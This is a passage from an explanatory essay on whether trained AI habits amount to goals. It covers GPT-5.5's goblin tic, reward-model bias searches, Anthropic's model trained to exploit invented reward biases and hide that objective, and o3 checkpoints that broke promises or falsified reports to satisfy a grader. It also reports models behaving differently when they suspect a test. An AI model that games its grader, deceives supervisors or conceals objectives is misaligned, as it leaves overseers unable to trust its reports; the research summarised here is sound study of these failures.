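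OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This reuse of answers may have mattered more than direct spread from the Nerdy prompt. The blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that goblin use rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but fell by 3.2% under the default one. (Android Authority's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* reports a nearly 40-fold rise for ChatGPT as a whole, but this appears to be the Nerdy figure.) GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

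In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately reproduced the habit in two much smaller models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using one system prompt throughout, then tested them with other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to the other prompts. One model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under the training prompt and 50.5% under the others.

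When the researchers trained a model under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", the habit mostly stayed with the prompt, and the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points. They think a habit spreads when the training prompt evokes a character close to the model's default, and stays with the prompt when that character is more distant. They measured the distance between the two characters from the network's internal activity. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, the greater this distance, the more the behaviour tended to stay with its prompt (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

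Earlier training could change this. The goblin gap fell to 51.3 points after the researchers had trained a model to give the same answers under Playful Mentor as it gave with no system prompt. The effect on other habits was larger. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a habit that would have appeared only with its prompt after a single stage may appear without it after a later one. But this is only an analogy for ChatGPT, because Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, while OpenAI's model first learned it from a reward.

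### Raccoons, pigeons and frogs

OpenAI also found the tic words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" when it searched the fine-tuning data. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

It is hard to say what the creatures on the list have in common. One reader of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before the cause was known, thought the goblins were mischievous sprites like those people blame for bugs in code. Another pointed out that programmers have long written this way, and quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome collects the characters a user types. This explains goblins and gremlins, and perhaps raccoons, which are notorious for getting into things, but pigeons are harder to explain.

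The boundary may also be less strange than it looks. OpenAI listed words that its model overused, and the list doesn't measure how strongly the model favoured each creature. Frogs may be missing from it just because users often ask about them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins when they tested that model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appears twice in the system prompt.

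ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins in ordinary conversation. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) describes a long exchange about a presentation, in which ChatGPT called a file conversion "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer added a line to his settings telling ChatGPT not to mention goblins.

### Searching for such biases automatically

OpenAI looked for the faulty reward only after people had noticed the goblins. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a way to look for such faults before a language model learns from them. The paper studies a *reward model*, which is trained to imitate human judgement and whose scores serve as the reward for a language model.

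Their method works as follows:

1. Several language models answer a set of questions on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model looks at the scored answers and suggests features that might raise the score.
3. A third model rewrites answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and a separate AI judge says which is better.
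5. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

For a feature A, the strength of the bias is the average difference between the two scores:

R(A) = average of [score with A − score without A]

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The two versions are otherwise nearly the same, so this test isolates the feature's effect better than OpenAI's comparison of naturally occurring answers. The result still depends on how carefully the rewriting model makes its changes.

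Wang and colleagues tried the method on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a standard ranking of reward models. For questions about the assistant's political opinions, the search found that the model scored answers higher when they had triple spaces between words. The discovery began with a single answer that happened to contain a typing error.

| Feature added to the answer | Change in reward | Judge prefers the altered answer |
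|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The preference also appeared for many other topics, though not all. A more worrying bias involved questions about events that never happened. Adding specific invented details to answers raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time. The search proposed 17 biases across seven of the 20 topics, and ten of them held up on new questions for both the reward model and the judge.

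A bias in the reward does not always become a habit in the language model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, and none of the original answers that Wang and colleagues checked contained triple spaces. But goblins occasionally appear in playful writing, so OpenAI's reward had something to strengthen. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model on the biases they found, though other researchers have deliberately taught one to exploit invented biases.

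### A habit or an end

A person who says "basically" in every other sentence doesn't usually want to say it. He may not notice the habit, and he wouldn't give up anything to keep it. Someone who loves goblins, by contrast, would steer conversations towards them, and if her editor banned the word, she might start writing about imps.

Three kinds of evidence would help to show whether ChatGPT's goblins are more like the verbal habit or the love of goblins:

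- **Giving something up.** The model accepts a cost, such as a worse result on a task, in order to mention goblins.
- **Finding new means.** When the usual route is closed, it finds another way to bring goblins in.
- **Defending it on reflection.** When it considers the behaviour and the reasons against it, it stands by it.

Nobody appears to have published a proper test of any of these for the goblins.

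The closest study on giving something up, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), concerns other preferences. Zhou and Ackerman first asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the rest. They then asked each model to write a competition entry and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking.

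The models wrote no better when offered an outcome they favoured, although they should have if they had wanted it. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when they were urged to try harder.

This does not prove that the models wanted nothing, since a conscientious translator might do equally good work for every client and still have favourite causes. A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the study, suggested that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that offering to fund something harmful, such as research on bioweapons, made the writing worse, so the models were not ignoring the stakes.

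Another reader pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models' reports of how motivated they were by a task matched the tasks they chose. The reply was that models that report liking a task may only be predicting that they will do it well. A similar experiment for goblins could promise the model that a winning essay would fund a book about goblins. A better experiment could let the model mention goblins only if it accepted a lower score.

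There is a little informal evidence about new means. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT models what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, a topic that makes it easy to bring up goblins. It also asked for their favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and whether goblins are good or bad. Each figure below is a count out of ten.

| Model | Favourite word is "goblin" | Mentions goblins when discussing fantasy | Calls goblins good | Calls goblins good with the Codex prompt |
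|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5.5, the model with the best-known goblin problem, never mentioned goblins when given the chance, and it usually gave "garden" as its favourite word. The author concluded that the goblins were probably not a product of training on human feedback, but soon had to add a link to OpenAI's explanation. The mistake shows that a habit can be strong in long, chatty explanations and absent from short answers. A desire to talk about goblins should have appeared in the conversation about fantasy, although ten tries per model is a very small test.

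The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of typed characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. This is a possible sign that the model had found a new way to produce goblins. But language models often draw badly with typed characters, and a single picture can't show that the model was trying to get around an obstacle.

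*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* comes closest to testing reflection, by asking GPT-5.5 whether goblins are good or bad. The model called them bad every time without a system prompt, but good every time with the Codex prompt, which tells it not to mention them. A settled attitude should not reverse like this, though the question was about goblins and not about the habit of mentioning them.

A better test would ask the model why it mentions goblins and whether it would choose to stop. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a method for writing such questions about other trained behaviours. The questions must not hint at any reason, such as company rules or training, so that the model gives its own. Even a good answer would need support from the model's behaviour, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models can state consistent preferences without working harder to get what they say they prefer.

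## The model trained to please a faulty judge

Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, gave a model detailed but false information about what its judges liked, whereas nobody had told ChatGPT that its reward favoured goblins. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of that information. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the experiment in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

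Researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have. In this fiction, reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. They give higher scores to Python code with variable names like "totalSum", although Python programmers normally write "total_sum", and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. Answers with unnecessary decimals, as in "August has 31.0 days", and stories that introduce their characters in alphabetical order also score higher.

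The researchers made the model so that other teams could try to discover its objective, which they also trained it to conceal.

### How the training worked

1. **Documents.** Another model wrote 522,670 documents, including company memos and research abstracts, set in a world where an Oxford study had found the 52 biases throughout the industry. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on this text. In a multiple-choice test on the invented facts, the probability it gave to the correct answers rose from 42% to 90% on average.
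2. **Examples.** They instructed the model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in private. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, and trained the model to imitate the answers alone. They tried to filter out every conversation in which any of five *held-out* biases could have applied.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model earned reward for exploiting the other 47 biases.

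The researchers held out five biases because they could train behaviours directly but could not choose which objective the model would learn from them. A model that had merely picked up 47 habits should not develop five more. The held-out biases favoured answers that:

- include a colour word when written in Spanish
- compliment the user when written in Chinese
- leave climate change out of discussions of the environment
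- add a rhyme about the task after a poem
- end a discussion of law by urging the user to call 911 about any crime they witness.

### Biases that training never rewarded

The *exploitation rate* is the number of answers that exploit a bias divided by the number that could have. If 100 answers contain a recipe and 30 of the recipes include chocolate, the rate is 30%. Marks and colleagues measured the average rate after each stage.

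| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rates start above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. The held-out biases ended with the higher rate, but perhaps only because those five may have been easier to exploit than the average bias. Their increase of 28 percentage points is more important, because the researchers had tried to keep them out of training.

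The documents seem to explain most of this rise. When the researchers skipped them and kept the other two stages, the rate for the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%. However, a manual check found that a few training examples exploited held-out biases, and the documents might have helped the model learn from those. The researchers therefore trained another version without the example stage, and its held-out rate still rose. This test was also imperfect, because an answer that earned reward for a trained bias could also exploit a held-out one.

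A second test used biases that did not appear in training. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a newly discovered preference, such as one for the word "riveting" or references to Harry Potter. They then asked the model about a different article and checked whether its answer catered to the new preference.

A suggestible model might copy any preference it had just read about, so the researchers repeated the test with articles that attributed the same preferences to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. Before the last two stages of training, the model followed preferences attributed to reward models about as much as those attributed to the other groups. After those stages, it favored the reward models' preferences more, and the gap had grown by 11 percentage points. The gap also widened, though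 by less on average, in models that had never seen the documents, so some of the growth remains unexplained.

### One rule or a list of wants

Marks and colleagues say that a language model has an objective if it "behaves consistently with pursuing" it in a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not encounter in training. The model need not represent the objective internally, and it may have other objectives that conflict with it. This definition resembles Dung's thin sense of a goal, but it explicitly requires the behavior to continue in new situations.

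The model exploited the biases 45% of the time, whereas one that cared only about its score and remembered every bias would do so nearly every time. The answers it learned to imitate had exploited the trained biases in only 31% of the cases where they could have. Planning in private had helped it to recall the biases, which suggests that it sometimes failed to recall them. Its earlier training to be helpful may also have discouraged changes such as adding chocolate to an omelette.

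Individually, the behaviours look arbitrary. The invented reward models give high ratings to compliments in Chinese, requests for a tip in German and French responses that ask the user no questions. Nothing about these languages explains the differences, just as nothing about Tuesdays makes pain matter less. But all 52 behaviours follow from one short rule, which is to do whatever reward models rate highly. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), points out that nothing else links them.

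Marks and colleagues use philosophers' distinction between *de dicto* and *de re* desires to describe the difference between following the rule and wanting each item on the list. Suppose the lobster is the most expensive dish on a menu. A diner who wants the lobster itself, whatever its price, has a de re desire, or one about the thing. A diner who wants whatever costs most has a de dicto desire, or one about whatever fits the description. Both order the lobster, but if the restaurant adds a more expensive steak, only the second diner will switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* notes that the terms have meant different things to different people.

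According to Marks and colleagues, their model has a de dicto desire to do what reward models rate highly. A model with a separate de re desire for each rewarded behaviour could have given the same answers in training, but reading about another bias would not have changed its behaviour. The test with news articles distinguishes between the two kinds of desire, as adding the steak to the menu does.

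Chappell's version of the Tuesday man also has a de dicto preference, because he disregards pain on a day he thinks of as Tuesday. His behaviour depends on what day he believes it is, much as the model's depends on what it has learned about reward models.

The distinction also affects what could count as the model's final end. Lillehammer (1997), writing about moral motivation, connects it with the difference between instrumental and non-instrumental desires. Someone might visit a sick friend only because it is the right thing to do, or because she cares about the friend. In the first case, she would stop visiting if she came to believe it wasn't right. If the model's desire is de dicto, it adds chocolate only because doing so earns a high rating, just as the first visitor goes only because visiting is right. Chocolate is then not an end for the model, and the only candidate is a high rating.

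The goal of pleasing the judge has a fairly natural boundary. The gerrymandering is in the imaginary judge's tastes, and the model reproduces it by trying to please that judge. A person who believed that a god rewarded suffering on Tuesdays might book his operations for Tuesdays, as Parfit's man might, but he would do so for the reward, whereas Parfit's man has no such purpose behind his indifference. Researchers who find a gerrymandered pattern in a trained model therefore have to check whether a simpler rule explains it.

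The model's behaviour also rests on a false belief about reward models. Real reward models give lower scores to answers that exploit the invented biases, so Marks and colleagues left them out of the training reward. Even Hume's followers could therefore fault the model's desire to add chocolate, which depends on that belief, though they could not object to its underlying desire for high ratings on the same grounds.

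A useful further experiment would convince the model that the Oxford study was wrong. If the model follows the rule, it should stop exploiting the held-out biases. It might still put chocolate in recipes, because training rewarded that directly and may have made it a habit as well.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They used the same documents but replaced the later stages with *preference training*, which takes a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question and makes the model more likely to give the high-scoring one relative to the other.

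Preference training made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate only the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. They suggest that their filter missed some conversations in which a held-out bias could have applied but the answer did not exploit it. Imitating those answers would have taught the model not to exploit the held-out biases.

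The test with news articles worked less well. Llama catered only slightly more to new preferences when the articles attributed them to reward models rather than to others, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped.

This mixed result suggests a third possibility, between 47 separate wants and a rule about reward models. A model might have learned to do everything the Oxford study described. It would exploit the five held-out biases, which were on the study's list, but ignore a preference it had only just read about. Llama's behaviour fits this explanation about as well as it fits the broader rule. Haiku's 11-point gap favours the broader rule for that model, but the replication adds little support for that rule.

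Sheshadri and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside Llama that appeared when the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended films, told users to vote or used needless decimals. The same pattern appeared when it read the documents about the biases. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism, although in the original Llama the pattern also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The finding would fit either the broad rule or the Oxford list. Anthropic switched similar patterns on and off in Haiku and found that these patterns helped cause the model to add chocolate.

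### Ends instilled on purpose

The experiment bears most directly on the weakest version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that agents with strange goals are possible. Marks and colleagues built a chatbot that has the objective, in their sense of "objective", of pleasing reward models even when it has learned that users dislike the results. They add that the same method could in principle give AI systems "a variety of objectives".

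Later work supports this, at least for behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some versions on 40,000 documents describing how a fictional AI model behaved, and others on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. All 56 resulting models showed their assigned behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

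But these results don't show that each model had a corresponding end. The researchers trained Llama to play the fictional model and measured how often it showed the behaviour in scenarios designed to bring it out, so a model could score highly by playing a flatterer well. Haiku exploited the biases without being assigned a role, but the documents described language models that learn to do so, and it may have been behaving as those models would.

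Developers can use the same approach for traits they want. A team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its supposed good traits and on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations improved its behaviour on every safety test, including tests unlike the training data. The documents helped on most tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably act on them. In another early attempt, the team trained the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and it began asking even in response to "What is 1+1?".

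These experiments show that one method can instil both admirable and absurd behaviour. They don't show that strange goals are no harder to instil than ordinary ones, because nobody compared the two under the same conditions. Haiku's answers also became less coherent the longer reinforcement learning continued. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a real reward model in the training reward, which would leave bad writing unpenalised, rather than to the objective itself.

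These results also don't show that AI systems are likely to acquire such goals by accident. Haiku was trained on hundreds of thousands of documents about fictional biases, and on answers it had written when explicitly told to maximise its score. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that real objectives probably emerge from a mixture of training data that may never state them. They chose this objective because they thought a model could realistically acquire it if it knew about the systematic errors in its reward. Wang and colleagues found that real reward models do have odd biases, and OpenAI's o3 has shown signs of trying to satisfy its grader, though nobody intended it to.

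## OpenAI's o3 and the wish to satisfy the grader

Marks and colleagues had to teach their model about 52 invented biases before it would try to please its judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar tendency that nobody had planted. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied o3, a model released by OpenAI in 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers. They tested four *checkpoints*, copies saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. This run aimed only to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used.

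The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader rewards. The agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward, but it wasn't reward-seeking in this sense because it had no notion of a grader.

### Why the two aims look alike in training

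Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and the grader runs each program through a set of tests. One version of the model has the goal of writing programs that work, and another has the goal of getting the grader's approval. If the tests are good, both versions write working programs and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one.

More varied training helped the CoinRun agents because running to the right earned no reward in some of the new levels. It can't help in the same way here, because the grader scores every training task. A model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict does well on all of them, even where the verdict is wrong. In those cases, a model trying to write a working program may earn less reward, and training pushes it towards satisfying the grader instead.

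In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) says the main argument that capable systems will come to want reward is that a system that understands its training but aims at something else will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then change it. He also gives reasons for doubt. Grading might be accurate enough that the two aims never conflict during training. People and organisations also don't usually pursue reinforcement for its own sake, and the closest human comparison he offers is a drug addict.

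A model's written reasoning sometimes shows its aim. A user asked one late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

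But a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues also cite Schoen and Nitishinskaya's finding, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), that a model's written reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to its final action. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers is unreliable too, because the model may disbelieve the claim or suspect it is being tested.

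### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, as Marks and colleagues had done. Another language model wrote thousands of style guides, news articles, meeting transcripts and other texts about how the grader liked code to look. Unlike the documents in the earlier experiment, these texts described only what the grader and other parties preferred, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

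The preferences were deliberately trivial. One was whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a *comprehension*. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop.

An early version of the method described one party's preferences at a time, and it failed. The researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model that only wanted to serve users might infer that they like whatever the grader rewards. The final version therefore puts the grader in conflict with someone else:

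1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. If the documents only drew attention to comprehensions, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

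The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least. They then tested the other parties against each other. With six pairings, three style choices and two directions, they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint.

When averaging over tasks, they converted each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 67% and a rise from 98% to 99% both roughly double the odds, so they count about equally. In percentage points, the second rise would seem negligible only because a rate of 98% has almost no room to rise.

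To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model anyone can download: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing version slightly favouring the grader. The researchers think that this version had learned its role less well than the others, and that the original model already favoured the grader. The user-pleasing version still favoured users more than the original model did.

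This makes changes in the gap better evidence than its absolute size. Documents about the grader might be more persuasive than documents about users, which would inflate every gap. But all four o3 checkpoints trained on the same documents, so more persuasive documents alone wouldn't explain why the gap differs between checkpoints.

### The trend across 14 sets of tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the o3 checkpoints on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten set the programming in a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted towards the result. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so reinforcement learning had not simply made the model more responsive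 to preferences in general.

The gap between the grader and users clearly grew in the short Python tasks, but it is uncertain whether it grew in a set of standard programming exercises. In tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap probably shrank, since the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that it had grown. They regard reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task rather than a general trait. Their results do not show, for example, how o3 would behave in casual conversation.

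Better recall may account for part of the trend. Answers from later checkpoints more often included information learned from the documents. Among the answers with the longest reasoning in the ten task sets with moral conflicts, the share that included it rose from about 1% to 11%. A model that had always tended to favour the grader would show a larger gap once it recalled the grader's preferences more often.

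The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. However, in each of those ten sets, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers passed this filter, so the check uses few examples from that checkpoint. The trend also comes from a single training run.

### The broken promise

Choosing quotation marks to suit a grader is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues next applied the method to honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then received a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could not both keep its promise and finish the task.

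The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it trained on any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to break promises. Its behaviour changed once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Under either belief, the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than it had before training on the documents, perhaps because they had made honesty more prominent in general.

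In a second test, the model had to falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences. Its belief about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint's honesty in these tests therefore depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would be rewarded.

### Models that had learned to cheat

A model can learn to cheat on tests without aiming to satisfy its grader. It might learn one trick that works and use it wherever it fits, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded passing tests, and both had learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues used these models to study whether such training also makes a model try to satisfy its grader more broadly.

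They again looked at the choice between comprehensions and loops, which had nothing to do with the cheating. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that Kimi absorbed the training less deeply. The documents also concerned an OpenAI grader and OpenAI's leadership, which may have meant less to a model from another company.

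A general rule of doing what the grader rewards would explain both the cheating and why a model starts writing comprehensions when it believes the grader likes them. A list of separate cheating tricks would not explain the comprehensions. In the terms that Marks and colleagues borrowed from philosophy, the desire to satisfy the grader looks de dicto, because its object changes with the model's beliefs about what earns approval.

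### Approval as an end or as a means

A pupil who writes what the teacher likes may love praise or may need good marks to get into university, and could behave identically in either case as long as the teacher is marking the work. Højmark and colleagues similarly distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, where a model wants approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, where it wants approval to protect something else, such as its present goals or its future influence. Their method doesn't separate the two, because both kinds of model change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change.

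According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a model might want a high reward on its current task, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want developers to deploy it regardless of reward. Kokotajlo adds that a model might aim to do whatever training would have reinforced, without wanting the reinforcement itself. Such a model would keep doing this after training ended.

A more innocent explanation is that the model treats the grader as the best evidence of what its developers really want. If a company's managers praise careful work in memos but pay bonuses for speed, an employee may reasonably conclude that they want speed. A model could draw the same conclusion about leaders who demand honesty but run a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means. The contrasting documents make this inference harder but don't rule it out. However, one late checkpoint described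 its own plan to break the promise as "explicit deception", which would be surprising if it believed it was doing what its developers wanted.

The same method could help show whether a model wants approval as an end or as a means. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that the grader's scores affect its training, and another that the grader still scores every answer but nobody uses the scores. A model that wanted approval for its own sake should try to please the grader in both cases. A model that wanted approval only to protect its goals, or one that wanted reinforcement, should stop trying in the second case. But a habit formed in training might persist in both cases, so continued effort alone would not prove that the model wanted approval as an end.

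### Evidence from newer models

The checkpoints came from a 2025 model. Evidence about later models is less direct, and much of it comes from *system cards*, the reports developers publish about new models. Anthropic looked for signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. It found them in about 5% of sampled training episodes even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

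In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reasoned about being graded, sometimes without putting it in writing. Fable 5's internal activity differed between tasks whose grading was easy to exploit and those where it was harder, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the activity associated with graders, the model's reward fell and its behaviour changed, mostly in style and presentation, but misbehaviour did not rise dramatically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, describes Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

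The evaluation organisation METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. Neither statement shows what goals the models have, since cheating can come from a narrow trick or from a general wish for approval.

Two posts from November 2026 discuss Anthropic's latest models. In one, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative. It took a couple of days, and this comparison used a single environment. Fable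 5.2 may have avoided the shortcut to please an evaluator, or it may have taken the added line as a hint that the user cared about how it did the task. Højmark and colleagues designed their method to deal with this kind of ambiguity.

Anthropic's figures concern a wider range of situations. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model thought it was in a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The system card gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test is not necessarily seeking approval.

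Together these findings make it likely that awareness of graders is common in current models and sometimes affects what they do. They don't establish that the released models put the grader's approval above their developers' wishes, as the late o3 checkpoint often did.

### Noticing a conflict and standing by a choice

The late o3 checkpoint meets the first condition, that the agent is competent and informed, better than the earlier cases do. It could write working programs, and it answered direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly. In the transcript that mentions "explicit deception", it recalled that OpenAI's leadership considered any broken commitment a failure. It then predicted that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and broke its promise. The model described what it was giving up, while the CoinRun agent showed little sign of noticing the coin it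 ran past.

The model was not fully informed, because the researchers had deliberately given it false beliefs about the grader and the leadership. It also had to guess whether it was in training and what would count as success. In this it differs from Parfit's Tuesday man and resembles someone who understands that Tuesday's operation will hurt more but is unsure what day it is. The researchers also chose this transcript as a clear example, so it shows that the model could behave this way but not that it typically did.

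The fourth condition, keeping the preference on reflection, is harder to meet. The model's reasoning in the transcript covers which action would satisfy the grader, but not whether satisfying the grader was worth a lie. Even someone who notices that conflict and makes a choice, thinking "this is dishonest, but my boss will be pleased," may be ashamed of it that evening.

Another o3 transcript comes closer, because the model explicitly ranks evaluators and graders above users' instructions. But it states this priority without defending it, and the researchers selected this example too.

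Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a current model that talks to users does not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the part that talks to an ambassador who sincerely offers reassurance while his government prepares for war. If he is right, a model could say in conversation that it no longer cares about graders' approval, yet still pursue that approval during tasks. If the model instead endorsed this preference, that would be equally weak evidence that the preference would last. Reasoning written during a task may be more closely connected to what the model does, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya's finding suggests that even this connection is often weak.

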